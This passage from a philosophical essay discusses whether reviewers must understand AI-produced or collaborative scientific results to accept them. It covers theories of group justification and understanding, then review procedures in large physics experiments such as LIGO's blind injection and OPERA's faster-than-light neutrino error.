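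Dellsén contrasts this with the fourteenth-century scholar Nicole Oresme, who believed that hot goat's blood could split diamonds. Suppose Oresme had worked out a theory of why it does so. The theory would not be progress, because it would be a false explanation of something that does not happen. But Oresme's readers could have explained the theory, defended it and applied it to rubies, and they would have felt that they understood. They could have discovered the mistake only from evidence about diamonds. Emmerson points out in *Understanding and scientific progress* that Dellsén's account gives justification no role. This may be acceptable in a theory of progress, but a reviewer has to decide what to accept before anyone knows whether the author is right, like Einstein, or wrong, like Oresme.

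Dellsén discusses a team that counts and classifies the grains of sand on a stretch of beach, an example from the philosopher Alexander Bird, who thinks that progress consists in gaining knowledge. The team adds to knowledge but hardly to understanding, so on Dellsén's account it makes little or no progress. By the same standard, a correct theorem that nobody can explain isn't progress yet. In *The Noetic Approach*, Dellsén gives a later version of the account, on which research makes progress to the extent that it *enables* relevant members of society to understand something better. An unread proof might then count as progress if people could learn from it.

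### Why understanding might matter anyway

Pritchard (2008) argues in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value* that understanding is the proper goal of inquiry. Heidari and Mohseni make the more modest claim that it is one indispensable aim of science. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. Most people would use its answers, and Heidari and Mohseni think they should. But nobody could explain why a vaccine from the oracle works, or carry on the research if the oracle disappeared.

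What they want science to preserve is "durable, collective human understanding". It is collective because different people may hold different parts of it, and durable because each generation has to be able to pass it on. They divide it into three dimensions:

- *Comprehension*: people can explain a result's claims, assumptions, methods and limitations. For an AI-written proof, this includes identifying the key ideas.
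- *Critical assessment*: people can challenge the result and, if necessary, reject it.
- *Capability retention*: the community keeps the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system. Mathematicians could reproduce the argument without the machine and extend its methods to new problems.

People can often understand an AI system's results, so Heidari and Mohseni worry more that relying too heavily on AI will erode people's skills and their ability to assess results critically. They cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which people learned to use a new programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Those who had AI assistance later understood the concepts less well and were worse at finding faults in code, and they had not saved significant time. The experiment tested learners, and experienced researchers may lose less.

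Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for valuing understanding. They consider it an achievement worth having for its own sake. It also lets a community anticipate and correct failures, including those of the AI systems it relies on. *The Industrialization of Research* similarly warns that if nobody can follow a theory, scientists may be unable to tell when it breaks down. Finally, Heidari and Mohseni argue that a society governs itself only if it can contest and correct what is done in its name, and that it must understand those actions to do so.

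They make this case on the assumption that AI already does the main work of research better than people do, with fewer errors, less bias and less wasted effort. They assume this so that their argument will still hold as AI systems improve. They assume only that the systems are competent, not that they share human values.

This assumption makes the second reason harder to defend, because people seem poorly placed to correct a system that finds errors better than they do. Heidari and Mohseni reply that a system's accuracy so far does not guarantee its accuracy in a new domain, and that confirming it requires a check that does not rely entirely on the system. A weaker checker can be useful if it makes different mistakes. If an AI reviewer misses ten wrong results, a person who independently catches 30% of wrong results would be expected to find three of them. But Heidari and Mohseni accept that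 the second reason would be weaker if people could verify that AI systems were both reliable and pursuing human ends. Their other two reasons would be unaffected, but neither has much to do with whether a result is true.

### The cost of waiting to understand

If AI could cure a disease years sooner by working without human researchers, people would die while the researchers caught up. Heidari and Mohseni give four replies to this objection:

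1. Their framework governs what enters the record as understood, so doctors may use a treatment that has passed its trials while others study how it works.
2. Using what nobody understands has costs too, because people give up the ability to anticipate and correct its consequences.
3. In the extreme, human survival may depend on being able to repair or replace the systems that people rely on.
4. In an emergency, speed may come first even in how people do the research.

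The first reply works well for a drug that already exists, but not for one that researchers would have found sooner if they had not stopped to understand each step, and that delay was the original complaint. The fourth reply addresses the delay by allowing an exception when the stakes are exceptional, the people affected or their representatives agree through a democratic process, the researchers disclose what they have done, and the results get priority for later study. But a democratic process may be slow in an emergency. Outside emergencies, Heidari and Mohseni concede that money spent on understanding results that already work can't be used to find new ones. They think their three reasons justify this tradeoff, but they do not say how many years' delay of a cure would be too many.

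### Feeling that one understands

A reviewer may also be wrong about how much they understand. Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, brought this worry into the debate about AI in science. They describe three illusions:

- *Explanatory depth*: a scientist believes they understand a phenomenon more deeply than they do, for example because they have a model that predicts it with 97 per cent accuracy.
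- *Exploratory breadth*: scientists believe they are considering every testable hypothesis, when they are considering only those that AI tools are good at testing.
- *Objectivity*: scientists believe that an AI tool has no point of view or represents all of them, when it reflects its developers and training data.

The illusion of explanatory depth matters most for premise 2. In one experiment that Messeri and Crockett cite, people who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, even without getting an explanation. Other studies found that people who searched the internet for explanations mistook access to information for their own knowledge, and that students who answered test questions with AI help overestimated what they knew. Messeri and Crockett also cite evidence that people like simple, quantitative explanations, and that such explanations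 can produce a feeling of understanding that doesn't match actual understanding.

These experiments mostly tested students and members of the public, so it is uncertain how strongly the illusion would affect an expert refereeing a paper in their own field. Messeri and Crockett expect the risk to be greater when scientists use AI outside their expertise. More accurate AI would not remove the problem, since a correct and fluent explanation can also leave readers overconfident. If journals adopted the individual requirement and asked referees whether they understood a result, some would sincerely say yes and be wrong. Asking them to work out a changed case without AI would be safer.

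### Understanding through skill

Stuart (2025), in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, is more optimistic about what people can gain from opaque tools. Stuart defines *pragmatic understanding* of a system as having the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully to achieve one's goals, and deserving credit for gaining those skills. A skill differs from a mere ability because a person learns it through deliberate practice and has some control over its use. For instance, almost anyone can see an X-ray, but a radiologist has learned to find a tumour in one, and may be able to do so before anyone has written down how.

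On this account, AlphaFold does not understand the proteins whose structures it predicts. Stuart follows the majority view among philosophers of AI that current systems cannot be responsible for what they do, so they cannot earn the kind of credit that pragmatic understanding requires. But a laboratory that learns to use AlphaFold well gains some pragmatic understanding of protein folding, because its members deserve credit for their skills and the program extends what those skills can achieve. Stuart adds that grasping an explanation often takes skill too, so practice with a tool may also help scientists understand why a result holds.

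Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao (2026), in *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy*, see computer simulations as a precedent for opaque AI models. Two decades ago, some astronomers thought that genuine understanding required solving equations exactly, so they dismissed colleagues who relied on simulations as not doing real theory. Astronomers now accept simulations and use them to connect their theories with phenomena as complex as the evolution of galaxies. Ting and colleagues think that opaque AI models could become accepted in the same way if astronomers work out how to validate them and which questions they suit.

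The comparison is encouraging but limited, because people wrote the equations in a simulation and can change one to see what happens. A biologist who is expert with AlphaFold may know when to distrust a prediction and how to use it to plan an experiment, but be unable to explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Stuart accepts that this skill is primarily an understanding of the tool, and only derivatively of what it is used to study. Pragmatic understanding therefore does not meet premise 2, which requires a grasp of why the result holds. It does give a reviewer reasons to trust or doubt a result, which is closer to what justification requires.

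### What follows for premise 2

Premise 2 is false as a general rule. The person who checked the proof about cubes and the reviewer of the lithium trial are justified in accepting a result without understanding why it holds. A defender could reply that understanding the steps of the proof or the design of the trial is enough. But then a person who knows how a proof checker works and why it is reliable could meet the requirement in premise 2 without reading the proof.

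The requirement to understand a result is more plausible if it is limited to claims that go beyond the conditions anyone has tested. Accepting such a claim may require some grasp of why it holds, since otherwise nobody can tell which changes in those conditions matter. This would apply to giving lithium to patients with kidney disease, but not to a theorem whose proof covers every case. Even then, a pharmacologist might know how the kidneys handle the drug while a psychiatrist knows how it affects mood, so there is no reason to demand that one person know both.

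## Knowing through colleagues: who holds the justification in joint work

When a pharmacologist and a psychiatrist treat a patient with lithium together, each has to believe the other about things they have not checked. This is *epistemic dependence*, which means believing something for reasons that other people have and you lack. If two people each have half the reasons for a result, it isn't obvious that either is justified in accepting all of it, or that anyone is.

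### Hardwig's argument

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, starts from beliefs that most people hold without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Evidence here means anything that counts towards establishing that a claim is true. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim, even if B lacks A's evidence, could not collect it and would not understand it.
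2. In that case, B has good reasons to believe the claim too.
3. Researchers are in B's position towards much of the work they build on, even in their own field.
4. Joint research nevertheless produces knowledge.
5. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or a group can know something that none of its members knows.

Hardwig defends the step from A's reasons to B's against the objection that people should think for themselves. Hardwig argues that in a society with a lot of science, more evidence bears on a person's beliefs than that person could ever collect. If beliefs were rational only when the believer had the evidence, people would become less rational as their society learned more. A person who tried to check everything would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs than one who deferred to experts. A patient can ask other doctors whether a cardiologist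 is any good, but then depends on those doctors too.

B's reasons are about A, so in Hardwig's view they add nothing to the case for the claim itself. If several people each believe a claim because the next person does, the last person in the chain must have the evidence. Many philosophers would say that a competent person's word is evidence too, since it makes a claim more likely to be true. Hardwig thinks most of the argument still holds if they are right, because B's reasons still depend on A's.

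### Ninety-nine authors

Hardwig uses a 1983 physics paper, three and a half pages long with 99 authors, to show how far researchers depend on each other. They had directed a beam of high-energy light into a chamber of hydrogen at the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center to look for short-lived charmed particles. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig that preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. The team then split into five regional groups, which looked through millions of pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the experiment took some 280 person-years, or seven 40-year careers.

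Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. A few people who knew the data best wrote a draft, and the team met to argue about it, but Hardwig doubts that even the writers fully understood the experiment. All 99 authors were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. Nobody could have repeated the work alone in time for it to be useful, since Bugg expected another group to have a much better technique within three years.

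Hardwig reduces this kind of work to five people:

- A knows *m*, and B knows *n*.
- C knows that A knows *m*, and that if *m* is true, so is *o*.
- D knows that B knows *n* and that C knows *o*, and that if *n* and *o* are true, so is *p*.
- E knows that D knows *p*.

None of the five has all the evidence for *p*, and Hardwig offers two ways to describe the case. Either D and E know *p* "vicariously", without having the evidence for it and perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the community of five knows *p*. Hardwig suspects that people will find the second easier to accept because it keeps the old idea that whoever knows something understands it and has the evidence, although the knower is then a group rather than a person.

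Both descriptions conflict with the individual requirement. A defender of the requirement could say that the charm experiment produced no knowledge, a position Hardwig admits is possible but finds unattractive. The two descriptions may also be compatible. *Group agency and epistemic dependency* argues that we can credit a group with a belief without denying it to its members, who can depend on the group as they would on a colleague.

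Small doubts add up in joint work. The conclusion *p* depends on four claims, *m*, *n* and the two "if" statements. If each is 95 per cent likely to be right and the errors are independent, the probability that all four are right is about 81 per cent. With twenty such claims, it is about 36 per cent.

### Why believe a colleague?

In 1991 Hardwig returned to the question of when B has good reasons to believe A. According to Rolin's *Trust in Science*, he answered that B needs evidence of A's character, meaning that A is honest, competent and conscientious, and can judge the limits of what they know. B could instead consider A's incentives, since fraud can end a career. Hardwig thought that good institutions reduce the need for trust but cannot remove it. The philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold gives two reasons to agree. Peer reviewers don't audit every stage of a project, so fraud can go unnoticed,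 and universities and journals often cannot punish it effectively.

On this view, scientists have to *trust* each other, not merely *rely* on each other. One trusts an agent who can be held responsible and who would betray that trust by cheating, whereas one can rely on anything that works. In *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, Koskinen (2023) argues that AI systems do not fit this picture because they cannot take responsibility.

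Other philosophers think Hardwig exaggerates how little B has to go on. As Miller and Freiman explain in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, these philosophers reply that people usually have indirect evidence, such as an expert's record of successful predictions or several independent reports that agree. Boaz Miller answers with a comparison much like that of the two parents with thermometers. Two scientists have equally good evidence that their colleagues are trustworthy, but one colleague has sound data and the other has defective data. Only the scientist whose colleague has sound data gains knowledge, so that colleague must hold part of what justifies the scientist's belief. An internalist could accept this about knowledge and still say that both scientists were equally justified.

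Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that scientists need to trust each other. For Machery, trusting a colleague means assuming that their reports are well supported, while relying on a colleague means assuming only that they can give well-supported reports and are trying to. A baseball manager relies in this sense on a batter who fails more often than not. Similarly, a lost hiker may follow directions from someone who sounds unsure, but will ask again at the next opportunity.

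This could keep research going in a field where fraud is common, but Machery says that someone who merely relies on a report believes only that it might be true. To accept the result, a reviewer would still have to look for further support, as the hiker does.

### Opaque and translucent dependence

Scientists can check some colleagues' work more easily than others'. In *Opaque and Translucent Epistemic Dependence in Collaborative Scientific Practice* (2014), the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht calls a scientist's dependence on a colleague *opaque* if the scientist lacks the expertise to do the colleague's part of the work or to assess it in depth. It is *translucent* if the scientist has that expertise but leaves the work to the colleague, usually to save time. For example, a statistician depends opaquely on the surgeon who removed the tumours in a study, but translucently on another statistician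 who analysed half of the data. Many cases fall between the two.

Jebeile's *Collaborative Practice, Epistemic Dependence and Opacity* (2018) applies the distinction to the Herschel space telescope, which operated from 2009 to 2013. A control centre received and processed the signals, a science centre and three instrument teams corrected them further, and astronomers then analysed the images. Each group worked on what the previous one had passed on, so a group that couldn't assess its input would pass on any error in it. Jebeile therefore thinks translucent dependence at every step would be best.

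Wagenknecht studied two research groups and found that scientists do not simply take each other's word. Rolin (2014), in *Susann Wagenknecht's "Facing the Incompleteness of Epistemic Trust"*, reports that they question colleagues about their work, sometimes watch them do it, compare what they say with background information, and ask other people for a second opinion. Questioning helps even when dependence is opaque, because a person who can't judge the answers may still notice that a colleague avoids a question or contradicts an earlier answer. But it may not reveal the error when a colleague is honest and confidently wrong.

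Spot checks are more powerful, but they take more expertise. If one in ten entries in a data set is invented, a checker who compares twenty random entries with the original measurements has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one invention. But the checker has to be able to read those measurements. Machery cites the head of a laboratory who had that ability but stopped reviewing a junior colleague's original data once the colleague's results, which were made up, became exciting.

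Shared training helps researchers understand more of the work they depend on colleagues to do. Miller and Freiman report that researchers from different fields gradually learn each other's background assumptions and negotiate over those that conflict, and that one person is typically responsible for combining the work. A statistician who has spent a year with surgeons still can't operate, but may know that surgeons record tumour size differently before and after an operation, and can ask which figure is in the data.

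### When is a group justified?

Hardwig's five people had C and D to connect the steps. Suppose instead that every member knows one step and nobody knows that the steps fit together. A chemist, a biologist and a toxicologist want to find out whether the pike in a lake are safe to eat. Each knows one fact:

- The chemist knows that a litre of the lake's water contains 0.5 nanograms (billionths of a gram) of methylmercury, the form of mercury that builds up most in fish.
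- The biologist knows that a kilogram of pike in such lakes contains about two million times as much methylmercury as a litre of water.
- The toxicologist knows that fish with more than 0.5 milligrams of methylmercury per kilogram are unsafe to eat regularly.

They enter their figures in a shared spreadsheet under the heading "mercury". The spreadsheet multiplies the first two, gets 1 milligram per kilogram and marks the pike as unsafe.

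The conclusion is correct, but nobody has asked whether the chemist and the biologist measured the same thing. Laboratories often measure all the mercury in water, and methylmercury may be only a tenth of it. If the chemist's figure had been for all mercury, the pike would have contained only about 0.1 milligrams per kilogram and been safe.

On a *summative* account, a group is justified in believing a claim if enough of its members are. If the three have not yet formed a view about the pike, this account correctly implies that the group is not justified. But each of them might read the spreadsheet and assume that the other two, who are careful people, have compared the figures. Each may then have good reasons to believe the conclusion, so the group would count as justified even though nobody has compared them. Hardwig warned about chains of trust like this one, which never reach a person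 with the evidence.

On a *non-summative* account, a group can be justified even if few or none of its members are. One version requires the members to jointly accept reasons that support the claim. The three could sign a report that gives their figures as the reasons and still not know whether the figures match. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey also objects that a tobacco company could avoid having a justified belief that smoking is harmful just by refusing, as a company, to accept the evidence. *Group knowledge* (2015) also finds accounts based on joint intentions inadequate and proposes a more liberal one.

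de Ridder (2014), in *Epistemic dependence and collective scientific knowledge*, doesn't rest the account on joint acceptance. Knowledge is collective, on this view, if scientists depend on each other so strongly that only a collective can meet the justification condition. This fits the charm experiment well. The lake team's members depend on each other too, but that dependence does not supply the missing comparison.

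Logicians use a still more generous notion, *distributed knowledge*. *Crowdsourced science* (2016) explains that a group has distributed knowledge of everything that follows from what its members know between them. The chemist and the biologist each know that their own figure is for methylmercury. It follows from their combined knowledge that the pike are unsafe, so the team has distributed knowledge of this even if the members never speak. They could work it out by talking, but they are not justified in publishing it until they have talked.

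Alvin Goldman, whose process reliabilism is the basis of the computational version, extended the theory to groups. A group's belief is justified if the group has a reliable way of forming it from its members' beliefs. Other things being equal, the belief is better justified if more members justifiably believe the claim and fewer justifiably reject it. If nobody in the lake team has a justified belief about the pike, counting members gives the group's belief no support. The team's procedure gives little either, since a spreadsheet that multiplies whatever people enter under "mercury" would often be wrong. A spreadsheet that rejected figures for different forms of mercury would be much more reliable, and could justify the team's belief without anyone comparing the figures by hand.

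On Lackey's own account, a group is justified in believing a claim only if a significant share of the members whose views count justifiably believe it, for reasons that are consistent with each other. The claim would also have to remain probable if the members disclosed all their relevant evidence and discussed it rationally. If the chemist had measured all mercury, disclosure would undermine the conclusion, so Lackey's account correctly implies that the group is not justified. But in the original case, disclosure would support the conclusion. If all three members believe it because they assume that the others compared the figures, the group may meet Lackey's conditions without having discussed the evidence.

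Goldman's account handles the case best because it makes justification depend on whether the group's way of working would have caught a mismatch between steps. The group is justified only if somebody checked that the steps fit, or if the group uses a procedure that reliably checks this.

Organisations can easily miss this kind of problem. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (2026) describes how they divide authority by subject, so an observation that spans several subjects carries less weight as it moves through the organisation. A technician who noticed that the heading said only "mercury" might struggle to get attention, because nobody has authority over the heading, while the chemist has authority over the water and the biologist over the fish.

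### When does a group understand?

Even if the team has compared its figures, it may not understand why the pike are unsafe. In *The Epistemic Limits of Language Models*, DuVall (2026) uses two definitions of group understanding from the philosopher Kenneth Boyd. On the *deflationary* account, a group understands something if all or most of its members do. On the *inflationary* account, a group's understanding does not depend solely on its members' understanding.

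On the deflationary account, the group requirement would be harder to meet than the individual requirement, at least for a group of three or more, because most members, not just one, would have to understand the result. The group requirement lets people share the work of understanding only on an inflationary account. *How Intellectual Communities Progress* (2020) notes that philosophers have said very little about group understanding, and suggests that it might reduce to what the group knows and believes. But if the lake team's understanding were just its distributed knowledge, the team would understand why the pike are unsafe before its members had spoken to each other.

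The philosopher Federica Malfatti points out that a community with a good division of labour can reach a level of understanding that a person working alone probably never would. This could mean either that colleagues help individual members understand or that the community itself understands. If no member understands the whole result, only the second reading would satisfy the group requirement.

Heidari and Mohseni warn that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. Suppose five people each memorise one line of the proof that the sum of the first few cubes is a square. Together they have the whole proof, but only in the way that a sheet of paper could contain it. If someone asks whether the pattern also holds for odd numbers, none of the five can answer, and they can't combine their lines to work it out, so it would be strange to say that they understand the theorem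 as a group.

One repair requires each member to grasp why their own part holds. This excludes the five people who memorised lines but not the lake team, since the biologist may know exactly why mercury builds up in pike and still never have spoken to the chemist. Another, which DuVall takes from Boyd's idea of *group grasping*, requires the members to recognise that they depend on each other. But the lake team's members do recognise this, and it may be why each of them assumed the others had compared the figures.

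A better test is whether the group can work out a changed case together. Suppose someone asks the team what would happen if bacteria in the lake started producing twice as much methylmercury. The chemist would have to estimate the new amount in the water, and the biologist would have to say whether the ratio between water and pike would stay the same. If the amount in the water rose to 1 nanogram per litre and the ratio didn't change, the pike would contain about 2 milligrams per kilogram. While working this out, the two would almost certainly discover whether their figures were for the same form of mercury.

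This test is not enough by itself either, because a group could follow a detailed rulebook and give the right answers without any member knowing why the rules work. Group understanding therefore requires that the members grasp their own parts and can combine them.

### Who answers for the result?

Sharing the work also makes it harder to find someone who can defend all of it. The philosophers Bryce Huebner, Quill Kukla and Eric Winsberg describe a crisis of accountability in research spread over many people, places and disciplines. Researchers constantly make choices that the evidence doesn't settle, such as whether to discard an unusual measurement, or whether a false alarm would be worse than a missed danger. They make these choices separately and with different interests and values, so nobody may be able to explain how the choices together affected the result.

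Suppose the chemist and the biologist in the lake team each want to protect the public, so each chooses an estimate 50 per cent above the most likely value. Each choice is defensible, but together they make the final figure 2.25 times the most likely one. The 1 milligram in the spreadsheet then corresponds to a best estimate of about 0.44 milligrams, which is below the safety limit. The team might still be right to warn people, but it should tell them that the warning comes from two cautious estimates. Nobody in the team can do that if the chemist and the biologist don't know about each other's choices.

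A list of authors does not show who can justify each part of a joint paper. Habgood-Coote distinguishes five roles of authorship, including allocating credit, helping readers judge whether a paper is credible, and supporting accountability. An author who deserves credit for building a detector may be unable to answer for the statistics. Habgood-Coote's own paper has separate labels for its spokesperson, writer and guarantor, although Habgood-Coote is all three. On a paper with 99 authors, readers would learn much more from such labels than from an alphabetical list.

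The University of Notre Dame's *Epistemic Trust* discusses another approach, in which senior co-authors share responsibility for the work of junior colleagues and should assess those colleagues' character and competence as well as they can. This gives senior researchers a reason to keep doing spot checks. But if de Ridder is right that only a collective can meet the justification condition, no senior author can give the full justification, however responsible that author is. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg propose instead that collaborations build *social models* of themselves, which describe who makes which choices and how their interests and values may affect the results. With such a model, the lake team would have seen that two people were adding a safety margin to the same number.

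### What the group requirement has to demand

The cases above show that a group can cover every part of a result and still fail to understand it. To avoid the objections, the group requirement has to demand that there is an identifiable group of people for whom four conditions hold:

1. For every part of the result, at least one member grasps why that part holds.
2. Wherever one part depends on another, at least one member knows enough about both to explain why they fit, and has checked that they do.
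3. The members can together explain how the parts support the conclusion, and work out what would follow in a changed case.
4. For every part and every connection, a named person answers questions and discloses the choices that the evidence left open.

This does not bring back the individual requirement. In Hardwig's example, D has to know that *n* and *o* together imply *p*, but doesn't have to grasp why *m* is true. Different people can also check different connections. If 99 contributions form a chain, there are 98 connections to check, but if each contribution depends on every other, there are 4,851. A result is therefore much easier for a group to understand if people can divide it into parts with few connections between them.

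The fourth condition is the hardest to defend as part of justification, because a result doesn't become less likely to be true when nobody takes responsibility for it. But outsiders need the condition, because E can accept *p* on D's word only if E knows that D is the person to ask, and a reviewer who isn't told who checked a connection may wrongly assume that somebody did.

Even in this form, the requirement does not hold for every result. Reviewers can accept the lithium trials even though no group fully understands the drug. In such cases, the same conditions can apply to the evidence instead. A statistician can explain why random assignment makes the comparison fair, and a psychiatrist can explain how the clinics diagnosed relapses, but somebody has to check that every clinic counted relapses in the same way.

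## How large experiments check results that no member can check alone

One person can check that every clinic in a drug trial counts relapses in the same way, but the equivalent check in particle physics takes hundreds of people. ATLAS and CMS, the two largest experiments at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, each have more than 3,000 members, and the ATLAS detector has about 100 million channels that record signals. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) reports that not every member reads every paper that carries their name. Members therefore follow a fixed procedure for checking each other's work.

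To see what the procedure can catch, suppose a detector measures the momentum of every muon, a heavier relative of the electron, 0.1 per cent too high. The W boson, which can decay into a muon, has a mass of about 80,400 MeV (millions of electronvolts, a unit of particle mass). The error would make the measured mass about 80 MeV too high, while the best measurements are supposed to be accurate to about 10 MeV.

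### From proposal to journal

At CMS, physicists propose an analysis to the conveners of a working group, such as the one on the Higgs boson. If the conveners agree, the topic goes into a database where, according to CMS, any member can see who is responsible for it.

A group separate from the analysis team calibrates the muon measurements for the whole collaboration, and other members review its numbers much as they would review a physics result. Junk and Lyons think this also guards against bias, because the calibration group has to give everyone the same numbers and can't adjust them to suit one team's hopes. The 0.1 per cent error would be this group's responsibility. The group also has the best chance of finding it, because its members can check whether muons from the decays of particles of known mass give the right mass.

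The team records its work in internal notes and presents it to other members, who question it. CMS then puts a review committee, typically of three people, in charge. ATLAS has an editorial board, which decides whether the analysis is worth publishing in the proposed form (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020, *A continuous integration and web framework*). These reviewers can find a gap in the argument, a source of uncertainty the team forgot, or a calibration it applied wrongly, but they would normally take the calibration itself as given.

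Next, everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft, twice at ATLAS. A physicist who studies a different particle might recognise the shift in the muons from their own work. But 3,000 readers can each assume that somebody else has checked, as the members of the lake team did. Junk and Lyons report that each institution has to read and comment on a quota of papers. The ATLAS spokesperson, who leads the collaboration, reviews the paper last and is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of the collaboration's results. No spokesperson could redo the analysis, so in practice they answer for the procedure.

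The journal's referees review the paper last. CMS reports that most of its papers appear without major changes, but referees sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed. Junk and Lyons value outside referees because a collaboration can fall into "group-think" after its members repeat the same arguments to one another. Referees cannot recalibrate the detector, though, so they would probably miss the muon error unless the result looked suspicious for another reason.

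### Blind analysis

Reviewers also struggle to detect a bias that the authors have not noticed. Suppose a team tries 20 ways of selecting from data that contain no new particle, and each has a 5 per cent chance of producing an apparent signal. If those chances are independent, the team has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent signal. A paper that described only the selection that produced the signal could look sound.

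*Blind analysis* prevents this by requiring physicists to settle their methods before they see the result. They can develop the analysis on simulated data, or on real data that should not contain the signal. For a precise measurement, the software can add a secret number to the answer, which the team removes only after everything else is final.

Junk and Lyons describe a Stanford experiment that levitated small niobium spheres to look for free quarks, which would carry a fraction of the electron's charge. In 1981 the team reported fractional charges in 14 of 39 measurements. But its members had decided which runs to accept and which corrections to make while they could see the resulting charge. The physicist Luis Alvarez suggested that the computer hide each charge by adding a random number to it until the team had made those decisions. The experiment published no further results.

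A secret number doesn't correct the muon error, which remains after the team subtracts the number. The strict standard for discoveries in particle physics doesn't correct it either. That standard requires that chance alone would produce so strong a signal less than about once in 3.5 million tries. It addresses random fluctuations, but a miscalibrated detector is wrong in the same direction every time.

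### LIGO's false signal

LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-wave Observatory, uses two detectors in the United States to search for gravitational waves, the tiny distortions of space that colliding black holes send out. By 2010 nobody had detected one directly. LIGO and its European partner Virgo authorised a small team to fake a signal to test whether their members would recognise a real one.

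The team had about five members, according to Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, two LIGO physicists who described the exercise in Nautilus. It could add a few signals by nudging the detectors' mirrors, or add none, and it sealed the details in an envelope. Everyone else promised not to look at the data channels that recorded the nudges. Under the rules in *LIGO Virgo firedrills*, the collaborations had to prepare a final paper and submit it unchanged if the envelope was empty.

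On 16 September 2010 LIGO's software picked up a strong signal, later revealed to be fake, within about a minute of its arrival. Nine people discussed it by phone for half an hour, then sent robotic telescopes to look for its source. Over the next six months, members tested the equipment and estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years. Hundreds of them argued over the paper's wording and settled on a title that claimed "evidence" for a direct detection. A separate committee double-checked the work, and LIGO reports that the vote to announce the discovery was unanimous. The laboratory's director revealed the fake on 14 March 2011 by opening an envelope in front of about 300 people.

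The analysts had found the simulated signal at the right time, but they thought it came from two black holes in the direction of Canis Major. The team that secretly inserted it had simulated a black hole and a neutron star elsewhere in the sky. Within hours, physicists traced both differences to the injection software, which used an outdated model of the wave and had a sign error for one detector. Once they allowed for these mistakes, their analysis gave the right answers.

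Planting a signal tested everything from the mirrors to the vote, which no review of documents could do. But it was a single trial, and a procedure that missed half of all such signals would have had an even chance of finding this one. Finding a planted signal is also little evidence that the same people would reject a false alarm. The lasting benefit was probably that members had agreed in advance how much evidence was enough. When a real signal arrived on 14 September 2015, they reused the 2010 checklist and adapted the plan for the committee.

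### OPERA's early neutrinos

OPERA, a collaboration of about 160 physicists, studied neutrinos that travelled 730 kilometres through rock from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. In September 2011, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2011) reported that the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) earlier than light would have. The two main uncertainties were 6.9 and 7.4 nanoseconds, so the chance of a random fluctuation this large was about one in a billion.

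The analysis was blind. The team deliberately used old settings from 2006 and left out several known delays, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive 1,048.5 nanoseconds early. It applied the corrections only after calibrating the whole timing system. They totaled 987.8 nanoseconds and reduced the apparent early arrival to 60.7 nanoseconds.

One of the calibrations was wrong. An optical fibre 8.3 kilometres long carried the time from the surface to OPERA's underground clock. Two methods of measuring the fibre's delay had given the same figure, 40,996 nanoseconds, and the team allowed for an error of 1 nanosecond. But while OPERA was collecting its data, a faulty connection added about 73 nanoseconds to that delay. The underground clock was therefore behind, and the neutrinos seemed to arrive early. Reich's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down* describes a second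 fault, which made the clock run slightly fast. The combined error was around 60 nanoseconds.

Several sensible checks had missed the fault in the fibre. Blinding keeps analysts' hopes from influencing a result, but it could not correct a delay in the fibre. The team found no significant difference between neutrinos that arrived by day and by night, but a constant delay affects both equally. In the autumn, CERN sent the neutrinos in short bunches so that OPERA could time them more directly. They still seemed early because the timing signal still came through the same fibre. Junk and Lyons make the general point that "a flawed result, when reproduced, contains the same flaws".

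Members found the discrepancy when they measured the fibre again in December 2011. To learn when it had started, they used old records of cosmic-ray muons that had crossed both OPERA and LVD, another detector about 160 metres away. These records had not been collected to study the speed of neutrinos. They showed that the difference between the two detectors' clocks had jumped by about 73 nanoseconds around August 2008 and jumped back in December 2011, when someone reconnected the fibre properly.

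ICARUS, a separate experiment in the same laboratory, meanwhile timed seven neutrinos from the same beam. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector* (Antonello, Aprili and colleagues, 2012) reports that they travelled at the speed of light, within the margin of error. OPERA repaired the faults, repeated its own measurement and reached the same conclusion in a second paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012).

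Some members had wanted more checks before the announcement. Physics World's *‘Tension’ emerges within OPERA collaboration* (2011) reported that a majority voted to release the result and that about 10 senior members left their names off the paper. They proposed, among other checks, a separate analysis of the arrival times, which would have required a very precise measurement of the cables. This check targeted the right part of the experiment, though it might not have exposed the fibre. Caren Hagner, a group leader who did not sign, said, "There are so many things that people outside can't check." Nautilus' *The Data That Threatened to Break Physics* reported that the member institutions voted 16 to 13 for no confidence in OPERA's leaders in March 2012. The vote fell short of the two-thirds needed to remove them, but the spokesperson and the physics coordinator resigned.

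### CDF's heavy W boson

Physicists found the fault in the OPERA result within months. They have had more trouble resolving a result from CDF, an experiment at Fermilab near Chicago that stopped taking data in 2011. In April 2022 the CDF collaboration published a W boson mass of 80,433.5 MeV in *Science*, with an uncertainty of 9.4 MeV. The standard model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, predicts about 80,357 MeV, give or take 6 MeV. The gap of 76.5 MeV is about seven times the combined uncertainty.

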